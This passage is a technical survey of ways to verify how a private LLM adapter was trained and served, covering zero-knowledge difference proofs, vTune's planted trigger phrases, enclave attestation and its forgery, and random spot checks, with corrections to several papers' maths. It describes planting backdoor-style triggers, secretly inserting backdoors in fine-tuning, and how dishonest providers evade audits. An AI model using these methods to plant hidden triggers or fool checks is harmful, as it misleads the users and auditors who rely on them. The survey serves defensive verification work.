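*zkLLMPoT* proves the finished model's loss instead of its training history, on the grounds that proving every backward pass of a large language model is impractical. The trainer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the trainer proves the model's loss on them. The work required therefore doesn't depend on the number of training steps. For a model with 13 billion weights, *zkLLMPoT* reports 131 seconds for the main operations, about half of what VeriLoRA needs for one training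 step of OPT-13B. Although the full title calls this a "proof of training", it establishes a claim about the model's behaviour, so an adapter trained from another base or on stolen data would pass if its loss was low enough.

### Planting triggers in the training data

Zhang, Pal and colleagues' vTune uses a test instead of a proof. It is for customers who send their data to a fine-tuning service and want to know whether the service trained on it. A dishonest service could return the original model unchanged, or train on only part of the data to save money.

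The customer copies some of the examples, adds a secret phrase (the trigger) to the end of each question, and adds another (the signature) to the beginning of each answer. A language model writes both phrases to fit the subject of the dataset but be very hard to guess. The customer mixes the altered copies into the data, usually at a rate of about 0.5%. After training, the customer asks the model roughly ten questions that end with the trigger. If the answers begin with the signature, the model has learned from the planted examples.

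Zhang and colleagues tested vTune on seven datasets, using LoRA adapters for three open models with 2 to 13 billion weights. In the results reported for the two smaller models, the trigger produced the signature at least 60% of the time in every case except one, a set of Japanese news summaries on which the smaller Llama model produced it only 36% of the time. They calculated that a service that ignored the data and guessed the most probable signature would have less than a 10^−33 chance of passing for every dataset, even though the test required only a tenth of the planted examples to work. The trigger also worked every time on two closed models they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. Planting the trigger had little effect on how well the models did their actual tasks.

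A service that guesses has almost no chance of passing vTune's test, but one that skips some of the training has a much better chance. For a test that plants 50 examples among 10,000 and requires half of them to work, Zhang and colleagues calculate that a service would have to train on about 35% of the data for even a 1% chance of passing. This assumes that a planted example works only if the service trained on that example. However, all 50 share the same trigger and signature, and in another of the team's experiments five planted examples were enough to make the trigger work every time. A random tenth of the data has about a 57% chance of containing at least five of the 50, so a service that skipped 90% of the training could often pass. Passing vTune's test is therefore good evidence that the service trained on some of the customer's data, but weak evidence that it used all of it.

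A service that found the planted examples could train on those alone. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to find these examples, it succeeded only in a very small dataset where they made up a tenth of the total. Searching for the most frequent ten-word phrases was more effective. In two of the five datasets they examined this way, the search led to at least part of the signature within 0.5% of the examples. Zhang and colleagues consider the search unreliable because the service doesn't know how long the phrases are, but it could try several lengths.

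vTune also can't establish which base model the service used, how long it trained, or whether it trained an adapter or the whole model. A service could fine-tune a cheaper model than the customer ordered, and the trigger would still work.

With vTune, the customer must be able to add to the training data before training starts, and the service sees all of the data. Afterwards the customer only needs to ask the model questions, so the service can keep the weights secret. With VeriLoRA, the contributor can keep both the data and the adapter secret, and the user needs only the proofs, the commitments and the public base. A buyer could use vTune when commissioning an adapter, but not when offered a finished one, because the training is over. Triggers that the contributor planted would be no evidence, since the contributor would already know the signature.

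## April 2026: proving how the fine-tuned weights differ from the base

*Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (Shang and Chen, April 2026) introduced proofs for claims about how a model's fine-tuned weights differ from the base weights. Because these claims concern only the finished weights, longer training doesn't add computation to the proof, as it does when a proof covers every training step. A later version of the paper, *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen), adds new experiments.

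Many users don't need such a proof. An unmerged adapter on the user's own copy of the base has low rank by construction, and a user who holds a merged file can subtract the public weights and examine the difference. The proof is useful when the merged weights are private, usually because the contributor runs the model and sends out only its answers. According to *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026), a paper on making small changes to large models, developers typically merge an adapter into the base when they release the result.

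Shang and Chen give the example of a cloud service that fine-tunes a customer's model. The policy allows only LoRA-style changes of rank 4 or less, but the service secretly makes a rank-20 change to plant a backdoor, or rewrites whole layers. An auditor who can't see the weights should still be able to detect this. But the proof covers only the weights the service committed to. To show that it uses those weights to answer customers, the service would need a whole-model proof that refers to the same commitment.

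### The parties and the permitted differences

The scheme has three parties. A provider publishes the base model W0 and a commitment to it. A deployer fine-tunes the base into W* and publishes a second commitment. A verifier, who knows both commitments and the policy on permitted changes, checks the proof without seeing W*. For a private adapter, the deployer is the contributor and the verifier is the base model user. Shang and Chen assume that the commitment to W0 is correct, which the user can check by recomputing the commitment when the base is public.

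Fine-tuning integrity is the property that the user accepts only if W* − W0 belongs to a permitted set. A proof of it must be complete, sound and zero-knowledge, and Shang and Chen also require it to be succinct. Its size and checking time may depend on the policy, for example on the permitted rank, but should hardly grow with the number of weights. They name such a proof a succinct model difference proof and construct one for each of three permitted sets:

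- **Low-rank**: the difference has rank r or less.
- **Norm-bounded**: the norm of the difference, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is at most ε.
- **Sparse**: at most k weights differ.

A policy can assign a different set to each matrix. It might allow low-rank changes to the attention matrices, small changes to the other large matrices, and changes to a few rows of the table that turns tokens into vectors. Developers who fine-tune a model repeatedly can also prove each stage separately and chain the proofs. But the limits then add up, so ten rank-8 changes can amount to a rank-80 change. A user who cares about the total change should ask for a proof against the original base.

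### The rank proof

Let W0 have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), with B = (1, 2)ᵀ and A = (3, −1). Then BA has the rows (3, −1) and (6, −2), and the merged matrix W* has the rows (4, 1) and (9, 2).

The contributor turns each matrix into a polynomial in two variables by using the matrix entries as coefficients. If the rows and columns are numbered from 0, the entry in row i and column j becomes the coefficient of XⁱYʲ:

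W0(X, Y) = 1 + 2Y + 3X + 4XY

W*(X, Y) = 4 + Y + 9X + 2XY

Subtracting the first from the second gives 3 − Y + 6X − 2XY, which factors into (1 + 2X)(3 − Y). The coefficients of the first factor are the entries of B, and those of the second are the entries of A. The same thing happens at any size. A rank-r difference is a sum of r matrices, each the product of one column and one row, so its polynomial is

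f₁(X)g₁(Y) + f₂(X)g₂(Y) + … + fᵣ(X)gᵣ(Y).

The polynomial of a higher-rank matrix can't take this form with only r products.

The contributor commits to W0(X, Y), W*(X, Y) and every f and g. The user then picks random values x and y, and the contributor reveals each polynomial's value there, with evidence that the values match the commitments. The user checks that W*(x, y) − W0(x, y) equals the sum of the products f(x)g(y). At x = 5 and y = 7, the difference is 126 − 170 = −44, and the sum is 11 × (−4) = −44.

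Now suppose the contributor has secretly changed the bottom-right entry of W* from 2 to 3. The difference then has rows (3, −1) and (6, −1), so its rank is 2. With the same f and g, the left side is now 161 − 170 = −9 and the right side is still −44, so the user rejects. The gap of 35 is the value of XY at the chosen point, which would be zero only if x or y were zero. With q possible values for each, this happens with probability just under 2/q.

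No single product f(X)g(Y) can equal a rank-2 difference, so whichever polynomials a cheater chooses, the two sides differ by a nonzero polynomial. For a matrix with d rows and d′ columns, that polynomial has total degree at most d + d′ − 2, so by the Schwartz–Zippel lemma a false claim passes with probability at most (d + d′ − 2)/q. As in Freivalds' check, the random point must be chosen last, because a contributor who knew it in advance could choose polynomials with f(5) = 9 and g(7) = −1 and pass.

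The number of revealed values depends on the rank, not the size of the matrix. A rank-8 proof contains 18 revealed values, 18 pieces of opening evidence, and 16 commitments to the f and g polynomials. In the KZG scheme that Shang and Chen use, each value takes 32 bytes, and each commitment or piece of opening evidence takes 48. The total is 2,208 bytes, which matches the 2.2 kilobytes Shang and colleagues report. The contributor's work still grows with the size of the matrix, because committing to W* involves every entry.

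### The norm and sparsity proofs

The norm proof uses random signs. The user multiplies each change in the update by +1 or −1 at random and adds the results to get a projection of the update. In the example above, the four honest changes are 3, −1, 6 and −2, whose squares add up to 50. One draw might produce 3 + 1 + 6 − 2 = 8 and another 3 − 1 − 6 − 2 = −6. Over all 16 patterns of signs, the squared projections average exactly 50, so large updates tend to have large projections.

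The contributor commits to m projections, proves that each one follows from the committed weights, and proves that none exceeds a threshold in size. Shang and Chen set the threshold at

τ = ε√(2 ln(2m/δ)).

With this choice, an honest update at the limit fails with probability at most δ. This guarantee is slightly weaker than the paper's definition, which requires honest proofs to always pass.

For a sparse policy, the contributor commits to a list of the changes and to a matching list of ones and zeros that marks where they are. One proof shows that the second list contains at most k ones, and another shows that the first list is zero wherever the second is. The user must still check that the contributor has declared every change. Suppose the real changes are (3, 0, 0, 2), but the contributor declares only (3, 0, 0, 0). The user picks random multipliers, say (5, 1, 8, 4), and asks for the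 weighted sum of the differences between W* and W0. The committed weights give 15 + 8 = 23 and the declared changes give 15, which exposes the omission. The check would miss the omission only if the last multiplier were zero, which has probability 1/q, and repeating it with fresh multipliers makes a miss less likely.

This proof suits methods that train a handful of special token vectors, but not LoRA, because LoRA's update BA usually changes nearly every entry of the weight matrix.

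### The lower bound for unstructured differences

Shang and Chen argue that short proofs are possible only because these sets have structure. Their theorem applies to a policy that limits only how many weights change, to less than a fixed fraction (under a quarter) of the total n. According to the theorem, a proof for this policy must have length proportional to n if it consists of a single message and is sound against a cheater with unlimited computing power.

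The second condition limits where the theorem applies, because practical proof systems are sound only against provers with realistic computing power. Shang and Chen acknowledge that the theorem doesn't rule out short proofs from such systems. Groth16 proofs are tiny whether or not the permitted set has structure, so structure mainly reduces proving time.

The argument for the theorem also has a gap. It relies on a problem in which Alice and Bob each hold a string of n bits. The strings differ either in at most t positions or in at least 3t, and Alice may send Bob one message to help him decide which. Shang and Chen state that the message's length must be proportional to n. A short proof would yield a shorter message, contradicting that bound.

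But the source they cite establishes this for a much harder problem. *The One-Way Communication Complexity of Hamming Distance* (Jayram, Kumar and Sivakumar, 2008) considers strings that differ in either n/2 − √n or n/2 + √n positions. For a million bits, that means telling 499,000 differences from 501,000. The paper also notes that a message of fixed length is enough when the two distances differ by a constant factor, as t and 3t do. *An Optimal Lower Bound on the Communication Complexity of Gap-Hamming-Distance* (Chakrabarti and Regev, 2010) shows that distinguishing distances of n/2 − g and n/2 + g requires communication that grows like the smaller of n and n²/g². Comparing randomly chosen positions achieves this bound.

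A small calculation, which is in neither version of Shang and Chen's paper, shows how easy their form of the problem is. If t is n/8, the strings differ in either at most 12.5% or at least 37.5% of positions. Alice sends her bits at 100 random positions, and Bob decides that the strings are far apart if more than 25 of those bits differ from his own. He is wrong less than 1% of the time, whether the strings have a thousand bits or a billion.

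The reduction has two more problems. First, one of the players has to run the prover, which needs both models, but each player holds only one. Second, Shang and Chen let the verifier see both sets of weights, so it could count the differences itself, and an empty proof would satisfy all the requirements. Some lower bound may hold when the weights stay hidden, but this argument doesn't establish one.

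### The published measurements

The two versions of the paper report different experiments. Shang and Chen describe a model with seven billion weights, for which the complete proof was 3.8 megabytes and took 8.2 minutes to generate on an A100 and 310 milliseconds to check. Shang and colleagues report results for GPT-2, for which the proof was 1.7 megabytes and took 6.2 minutes to generate and 10.5 milliseconds to check. Because their prototype simulates its polynomial commitments, these timings show how the work scales with matrix size and rank, but not how long a real system would take.

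The reported 0.02 milliseconds to check a rank-8 proof is too short for real KZG commitments, because checking those requires a slow operation called a pairing. Shang and colleagues report 3.2 milliseconds to check a Groth16 proof, which takes about three pairings. A KZG opening can be checked with two, so checking a real rank proof would probably take at least two milliseconds, which is still fast enough for any buyer.

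Proving time matters more, and the two versions' figures for it are hard to reconcile. At the revised version's rate of 28.6 seconds for a 4096 × 4096 matrix, a model with seven billion weights would take more than three hours, about 24 times the eight minutes Shang and Chen reported. A graphics processor might account for some of the difference, but eight minutes is not a safe estimate for a contributor to plan on.

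The proof sizes are more reliable, since they follow from counting the values and commitments. A rank proof stays the same size as the matrix grows. GPT-2 has 48 large matrices, so rank-8 proofs for all of them would take only about 106 kilobytes. Most of the 1.7 megabytes must therefore come from other kinds of proof, probably the norm proofs, which are 67 kilobytes each, about 30 times the size of a rank-8 proof. A contributor whose policy allowed only LoRA changes would send much less data.

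Both versions also report how well the proofs detect cheating. In the first version, an attention update of rank above the permitted 8 failed with probability above 99.999%. An undeclared change to an extra weight escaped the sparsity proof with probability below 10⁻¹⁰. Both figures are consistent with the algebra, which predicts even smaller chances of escape. For the norm proof, Shang and Chen report that any update more than 10% over the limit fails with near certainty. The revised version gives a detection rate of 99.6% for updates with 1.5 times the permitted norm. Neither result is possible with the threshold printed in the paper.

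### The threshold in the norm proof

The experiment in the revised version used 40 projections and δ = 0.005, for which the formula gives a threshold of about 4.4ε. If an update is spread over many weights, its projections follow a bell curve whose standard deviation equals the update's norm. For an update of norm 1.5ε, a projection must be 2.93 standard deviations from zero to exceed the threshold, which has a probability of 0.34%. The probability that at least one of the 40 projections exceeds it is about 13%, far below the reported 99.6%. This calculation and those that follow are not in the paper, but they use its formula.

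A detection rate of 99.6% would require a threshold of about 2.3ε. With that threshold, an honest update exactly at the limit would fail about 60% of the time, so the prototype may use a different threshold from the printed one. With the printed formula and the same δ, the proof would need roughly 50,000 projections to reach 99.6%. The first version's claim is further off. With 40 projections and its δ of 2⁻³⁰, the threshold is 7.1ε, and the chance of catching an update 10% over the limit is about one in 200 million.

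The error is in the proof of soundness. Shang and Chen rely on Hoeffding's inequality, by which a projection is rarely much larger than the norm of the update. They can use this to show that honest updates pass. To show that oversized updates fail, they would need a lower limit on the probability that a large update has large projections. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit on that probability, but their proof uses it as a lower limit. The revised version repeats the step in its appendix.

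The test never works for some updates. If a contributor changes a single weight by 4ε, every projection is either 4ε or −4ε, which is within the 4.4ε threshold. Adding more projections doesn't help, because the threshold rises with m.

The first version's formal definition of the norm also doesn't match its test. The definition limits the greatest factor by which the update can stretch a vector, but the projections measure a different quantity. For example, an update that adds ε to each of the 4,096 diagonal entries of a matrix has a stretching factor of exactly ε, so it is permitted. But its projections are typically around 64ε, so an honest contributor who submitted it would almost certainly fail.

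The simplest repair is to add up the squared projections instead of testing each one separately. *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a check of this kind in a system for federated learning, where several organisations train a model together and each must show that its update is not too large. With 40 projections and the same 0.5% chance of rejecting an honest update, the sum of squares would catch an update of norm 1.5ε about 88% of the time, and around 85 projections would raise that to 99.6%. The sum would also always catch a single weight changed by 4ε.

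A contributor can also avoid projections. *Armadillo* (2025), another paper on combining updates from many parties, describes a proof that covers every entry of the committed vector plus four extra numbers. The squares of these four numbers must add up to the squared limit minus the sum of the squared changes. Every non-negative whole number is a sum of four squares and no negative number is, so the prover can find them only if the update is within the limit. This bound is exact, but the work the proof takes grows with the number of weights.

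The random-sign method likewise requires more computation than it first appears to. Shang and Chen state that the user's checking time doesn't depend on the size of the matrix, but the user has to regenerate a random sign for each weight in each projection. For 40 projections of a 4096 × 4096 matrix, that means 671 million signs, and the reported checking time of 0.39 milliseconds probably doesn't include generating them. The formula for m, the number of projections, is also strange, because m falls as ε grows, and ε depends on the units used to measure the weights. With the experiment's settings, the formula gives three projections, but the experiment used 40.

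### What the opened values reveal

The rank proof doesn't have this error, but it isn't zero-knowledge as written. The contributor reveals W*(x, y) and every f(x) and g(y). As in plain sum-check, each value gives a linear equation in the secret weights. In the example, f(5) = 11 means b₁ + 5b₂ = 11, and a second proof at x = 2 would add b₁ + 2b₂ = 5, which determines B.

A real adapter is safer because each f has as many coefficients as the matrix has rows. Each proof reveals one equation per polynomial, so with 4,096 rows, a contributor who publishes a single proof for all buyers leaves nearly everything unknown. A contributor who answered a fresh challenge from every user would reveal the whole adapter after 4,096 proofs about the same commitments.

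Even a single proof lets an outsider test a suspicion that a private model is a copy of a fine-tuned model on Hugging Face. The outsider can evaluate the public model's polynomial at x and y and compare the result with the revealed value. A match would be practically conclusive. Shang and Chen base their claim of zero-knowledge on hiding commitments, which are supposed to prevent such tests, but a commitment can't hide a value that the contributor then reveals. Shang and colleagues' version reveals the same values.

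The usual fix is to hide the values too. Zhu and colleagues use Pedersen commitments, which hide a value v as gᵛhˢ, where g and h are public elements of a suitable mathematical group and s is a random number. Multiplying a commitment to 3 by a commitment to 4 gives a commitment to 7, so a user can add hidden values without learning them. Products of hidden values require a short extra proof. Zhu and colleagues use a proof that one hidden value is the square of another, and a similar proof works for the product of two different values.

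For a rank-8 claim, the contributor would commit to the 17 secret values, prove that the eight products are correct, and let the user check the final sum using the commitments. W0(x, y) can stay visible because the base is public. The contributor would also have to prove that each hidden value comes from the committed polynomial, which hiding versions of polynomial commitments support. This would make the proof somewhat larger, but its size would still depend only on the rank.

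### Rounding after a merge

A more serious difficulty for LoRA is that a stored merged model usually doesn't differ from its base by a low-rank matrix, because rounding the merged weights raises the rank of the difference. For example, if B = (0.6, 1.2)ᵀ and A = (0.6, 1.1), the rows of BA are (0.36, 0.66) and (0.72, 1.32). The second row is twice the first, so the rank is 1. If the computer stores only whole numbers, the rows become (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the rank is 2. Neither version of the paper discusses this problem, although merged models are the main reason to want a difference proof.

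Real models use finer steps, but the effect is the same. Many developers publish weights in BF16, a format that keeps eight significant binary digits. According to *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026), the gap between a weight w and the next value in this format is between |w|/256 and |w|/128, and a change smaller than half the gap is lost. Near 0.05 the gap is about 0.00024, so a change of 0.0001 is lost, while a change of 0.00013 becomes 0.00024. In part of SmolVLA, a model for controlling robots, 88% of the weights are too large for a change of 0.00001 to have any effect.

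Fine-tuning often makes changes this small. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) compares published BF16 models from before and after a stage of training and reports the share of weights that are exactly equal. The share was 48% for a model with one billion weights and ranged from 26% to 79% for models with seven or eight billion. Those models were trained with methods other than LoRA, but a merged adapter has to be stored in the same format. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* describes the same loss for merged adapters and notes that changes that survive rounding move a weight by a whole step. Some releases use coarser formats than BF16, with larger steps.

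Whether rounding erases a change depends on the size of the base weight as well as on BA, so the rounding errors have no low-rank pattern. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, the stored difference will usually have a rank in the thousands. Shang and Chen suggest setting the limit at twice the training rank when the user isn't sure how the contributor trained, but that would only raise it from 8 to 16. An honest contributor who committed to the merged BF16 weights would therefore fail the rank test.

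The test can accept an honest adapter only if the contributor commits to the sum before rounding it. In the small example, B is (6, 12)ᵀ and A is (6, 11) in tenths, so their product has the rows (36, 66) and (72, 132) in hundredths, and its rank is exactly 1. The proof system works with numbers of about 256 bits, which leaves plenty of room for the extra digits. An experiment with artificial matrices would work the same way if the program created each difference as an exact product, so good results there don't show that the proof can handle a stored model.

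But the model then runs on the rounded BF16 weights, while the commitment in the rank proof is to the exact sum. If the contributor later proves an answer using the BF16 weights, or delivers them as a file, those weights won't match the commitment, so nothing connects them to the rank proof.

To connect them, the contributor could commit to A, B and the stored W*, and prove that every stored weight is the correctly rounded value of the corresponding entry of W0 + BA. Shang and Chen's policy language cannot express this. It can require a difference to be both low-rank and small, whereas merged weights differ from the base by a low-rank matrix plus a small rounding error. The limit on that error must also be strict, because a contributor who could round each weight up or down at will would have 16.8 million free choices in a 4096 × 4096 matrix, enough to hide a change of almost any rank.

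Proving the rounding takes at least one table lookup per weight, so the computation would grow with the model's size. It should still be feasible, because a model with seven billion weights would need perhaps seven to twenty billion lookups, done once, and Solberg's largest proofs already use about 700 billion. Hiding the weights, which *Sable* doesn't do, would require more computation.

A contributor can avoid the problem by leaving the adapter unmerged, if the slight delay this adds is acceptable. Rounding the entries of A and B changes the adapter a little but can't raise the rank of their product above r.

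## Secure hardware, spot checks and escrow as cheaper routes

A contributor who can't spend hours generating a proof has faster options, but each requires the user to accept a weaker guarantee or trust somebody else. The two sides can rely on a chip manufacturer's secure hardware, check only a random sample of the computation, or let an outside inspector see the weights.

### Running the adapter inside an enclave

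An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts so that the machine's owner can't read it. The processor can also use a key certified by its manufacturer to sign a report identifying the software running there. Checking this report from another computer is called remote attestation.

Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, built a service for a private adapter and a public base. They used Intel's TDX, which turns a whole virtual machine into an enclave. The contributor and the user first agree on the software and the base weights, and then follow these steps:

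1. The contributor encrypts the adapter and stores it with the cloud company that owns the machine.
2. As the virtual machine starts, the processor records hashes of the firmware, the operating system and the program that will run the model. These hashes are the measurements.
3. The contributor and the user connect separately, and each sends a random number. The processor signs a report that covers the measurements, the random number and the connection's public key.
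4. Each side checks the signature, the measurements and whether the processor has current security updates. The random number shows that the report is new, and the public key shows that it belongs to the machine at the other end of the connection.
5. The contributor sends the decryption key. The program decrypts the adapter in memory and checks its hash, its matrix shapes and the hashes of the base weights.
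6. The user sends a prompt and receives the answer.

In step 5, the program passes the bytes it has just checked directly to the model software. If it reopened the files, the machine's owner could have swapped them after the check. Li and colleagues also confirmed that the adapter had an effect, because a program can load a valid adapter and then multiply its output by zero. The checks can be strict. Before one experiment, an automatic update changed three entries in the start-up log, so the contributor's software did not release the key.

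This service supports the product and same-adapter claims because one adapter with a fixed hash produces every answer. It also supports the difference claim because the program checks both the base weights and the adapter's rank. The user never sees BAx, so they can't solve for the adapter's weights, but they can still train an imitation on the answers.

The user needs a separate hash for the base weights. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a report with a single hash for the base and adapter together. A user without the adapter can't recompute that hash, so they can't use it to check which base model was used.

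The other two claims, about training and behaviour, require the enclave to run a different program. *PAL*M* (2026) extends attestation to fine-tuning and evaluation, which would cover both. Hardware can therefore support all five claims, but only for people who trust the manufacturer and all the measured software. Li and colleagues also warn that attestation doesn't stop side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as the timing of memory accesses.

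### What confidential computing costs

In Li and colleagues' system, connections and checks added 0.23 to 0.27 seconds per request. The computation was slow because it ran on an ordinary processor. With an 8-billion-weight model, the enclave produced about two tokens a second, while an NVIDIA H20 graphics processor in confidential mode produced 72. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) compared enclaves on ordinary processors with H100s in confidential mode and found that the enclaves can still be cheaper for some workloads.

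In confidential mode, a graphics processor becomes part of the enclave and encrypts its traffic with the main processor. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that this slowed a well-configured B200 system by 1 to 3% when running models and by 10 to 13% when training on eight processors. With unmodified software, the slowdown was 30 to 40%.

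The calculations run at full speed, but encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each command the graphics processor receives. In a synthetic test, one model step needed about 181 commands. Confidential mode made the step take 2.4 times as long when the commands were sent one by one, but only 4% longer when they were recorded in advance as a single batch. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, measured speed but did not test security.

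*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found that users of the older H100 waited 22 to 28% longer for the first token in confidential mode. Throughput fell by 15.0% and 17.5% for two models. The paper reports these losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because it calculates them relative to the lower, confidential speed. All of these overheads are small compared with that of FlashProve, which needs at least 72 times as much computing as running the model.

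Another design, *SecureInfer* (2025), runs only the LoRA adapters and other sensitive operations in the enclave and sends the remaining matrix products to an ordinary graphics processor. The enclave has to disguise the vectors it sends out, because anyone who saw the activations before and after an adapted layer could learn about BAx much as ZKLoRA's user does.

### Forged reports

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a physical attack on enclaves, disclosed in October 2025, that costs less than $1,000. A device placed between a server's memory and its processor records the traffic between them. The traffic is encrypted, but current Intel and AMD servers always encrypt the same value at the same address in the same way, so an eavesdropper can recognise repeats.

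Intel's software signs each report using a new secret number, which determines which entries it reads from a table. Chuang and colleagues worked out which entries it had read by matching encrypted values, and this revealed the number. From the number and the finished signature, they could calculate the signing key and then sign a report about any software on any computer, without an enclave. They also passed NVIDIA's check with a report from a different machine while running the work unprotected. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a research forum, they forged an Intel report with nonsensical measurements that still verified at the highest trust level.

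Step 4 of Li and colleagues' procedure would not catch such a forgery, because the stolen key came from a fully updated machine. With such a key, a contributor could report a test that never took place. A user could do more lasting damage with a fake enclave, because the contributor would send it the decryption key and could not make the adapter's weights private again.

Intel and AMD consider physical attacks out of scope for their enclaves, and Intel has said it can't fix the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. Chuang and colleagues describe a workaround in which only processors known to be in a secure place, such as a large cloud company's data centre, are accepted. The machine should then belong to neither the contributor nor the user, and both have to trust the company that owns it.

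### A test inside an enclave

An enclave can also keep a test secret from the contributor. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), a model's owner sends an encrypted model to an enclave, and an auditor sends an encrypted test program and questions. The enclave runs the test, releases one overall result and signs a statement linking that result to the hashes of the model, program and questions. The statement goes into a public log. Another enclave can serve the model after checking that its hash matches the one in the log.

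This supports the behaviour claim and makes it hard to train on the test questions, since the contributor never sees them. It also avoids the problem with Reflection 70B, where the testing firm couldn't tell which model it was accessing.

Schnabl and colleagues tried the design with an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which have no graphics processor. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor without an enclave. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, or about 48 times as much. The factor in the paper's introduction is 21.7, but in the results that figure belongs to an ordinary processor without an enclave. They also had to compress the model's weights to 4 bits to fit it into memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version.

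In an optional first step, an enclave compresses the model and signs a statement linking the hashes of the original and compressed versions. A similar enclave program could merge a rank-8 adapter into the public base and sign the hash of the rounded result. That would establish the difference claim for a stored merged model without the billions of lookups a cryptographic proof would need.

### Opening a random sample

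Spot checks let the provider run a model on ordinary hardware. The provider saves the intermediate values, sends the user a commitment to them along with the answer, and keeps serving. The user then picks some token positions and layers at random, and the provider opens the values there for the user to check.

LambdaClass' *CommitLLM* (2026) does this for models with public weights. It uses Freivalds' check with secret random multipliers, which the user can prepare in advance. Suppose the weight matrix W has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the secret multipliers are 3 and 5. The user adds three times the first row to five times the second and stores the result, (18, 26). If the provider claims that Wx = (17, 39) for x = (5, 6), the user compares 3 × 17 + 5 × 39 with 18 × 5 + 26 × 6. Both equal 246, so the claim passes. If the provider had claimed (17, 40), the first sum would be 251 and the check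 would fail. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, each check takes 8,192 multiplications, while recomputing the product takes 16.8 million.

The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, which developed CommitLLM with LambdaClass, reports that recording the values slows generation by 12 to 14%. This excludes the time needed to make the commitments, which is longer and which the prototype also spends before it finishes a request. For Llama 70B, checking ten layers takes the user 1.3 milliseconds per token, and checking every layer takes about 10 milliseconds. CommitLLM checks the matrix products exactly but allows small floating-point differences in attention.

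*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reduces the provider's overhead to about 1%. The provider commits to the activations as a polynomial, and the user recomputes selected entries from the model's weights. On a ten-second run of a 13-billion-weight Llama 2, the provider needed an extra 99 milliseconds and the user's checks took 12 milliseconds. The method detected 96% of the attacks the team tried, but it doesn't prove which model produced the values.

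Detection also depends on which layers are checked. When the checks always covered the most influential layers, a provider who knew this could escape detection every time by altering the others, though only 4% of the attacks both escaped and changed the output. When the checks covered random layers, 20% of attacks escaped and 11% both escaped and changed the output.

A small sample usually misses a single false step. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) divided a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 into 163 parts and proved five of them, the two at the ends and three chosen at random, in 21 minutes. If one of the 161 parts between the ends were false, this audit would miss it 98% of the time, and a user would need 160 independent audits of the same fault for a 95% chance of finding it. The user must also supply fresh randomness after the provider has committed. If a hash of the commitment determines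 the sample, the provider can try new commitments until the sample avoids the false part. Each attempt takes 12.5 milliseconds for GPT-2.

A contributor could reduce ZKLoRA's proving time in the same way by proving only eight of an adapter's 80 modules, chosen at random after inference. But if they had cheated in just one module, this would catch them only 10% of the time, and false answers at one layer might be enough to improve a test score.

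Sampling works better for a service that answers questions for months. In *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), an auditor poses as an ordinary customer and demands proofs for a few random requests. In their example, the provider cheats on 10% of requests and each audit has only a 1% chance of detecting a false answer, yet about 3,000 audits detect the cheating with 95% probability. Auditing at this scale reduces the provider's throughput by about 1%. Guo and colleagues assume that the provider cheats to save money and therefore has to do it often, whereas someone selling a single adapter may need to cheat only once.

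### What spot checks reveal about a private adapter

In CommitLLM, the user prepares the combination (18, 26) from the public W. For a private adapter, the user would need the same kind of combination of the rows of BA, but can't compute it because BA is secret. Lim and Yong point out that publishing a commitment doesn't solve this, because it doesn't let an auditor calculate with secret weights. TensorCommitments has the same problem because it gives the user the weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reduces proving time from minutes to milliseconds, but its verifier also needs to look up individual weights of the correct model.

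The contributor could compute the combination for the user and prove that it came from the committed weights. The contributor needs the multipliers to do this, so the user can reveal them only after the answers are fixed. The user then needs new multipliers for the next test, so each test discloses another combination of the rows of BA.

Let B = (1, 2)ᵀ and A = (3, −1), so that BA has the rows (3, −1) and (6, −2). With the multipliers 3 and 5, the contributor discloses (39, −13), which is 13 times A. For x = (5, 6), the user also has the answer (9, 18). The combination gives 39 × 5 − 13 × 6 = 117 for the same x, so dividing the answer by 117 gives the column that must multiply (39, −13):

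(9/117, 18/117)ᵀ × (39, −13) = BA.

One combination and one answer have revealed the whole module, which would otherwise have taken two answers.

The saving is much greater for a large matrix. Let the columns of X be r activations and the columns of Y their answers, and let the rows of S be r disclosed combinations. If these are independent enough for SX to have an inverse, then

BA = Y(SX)⁻¹S.

Every row of BA is a linear combination of the r rows of A, so r independent combinations reveal every direction the adapter responds to. The user then needs only r answers to learn what the adapter does with each direction. With fewer than r combinations, at least one direction remains unknown, and the user still needs a full set of answers for exact recovery.

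For a 4096 × 4096 matrix at rank 16, the product BA has 130,816 degrees of freedom, 256 fewer than the number of weights in A and B, because many pairs have the same product. The table shows how much k independent combinations reveal. To recover BA exactly, the user would also need answers for the number of independent activations in the last column.

| Combinations disclosed (k) | Degrees of freedom revealed | Answers still needed |
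|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4,096 |
| 1 | 3% | 4,096 |
| 8 | 25% | 4,096 |
| 15 | 47% | 4,096 |
| 16 | 50% | 16 |
| 4,096 | 100% | 0 |

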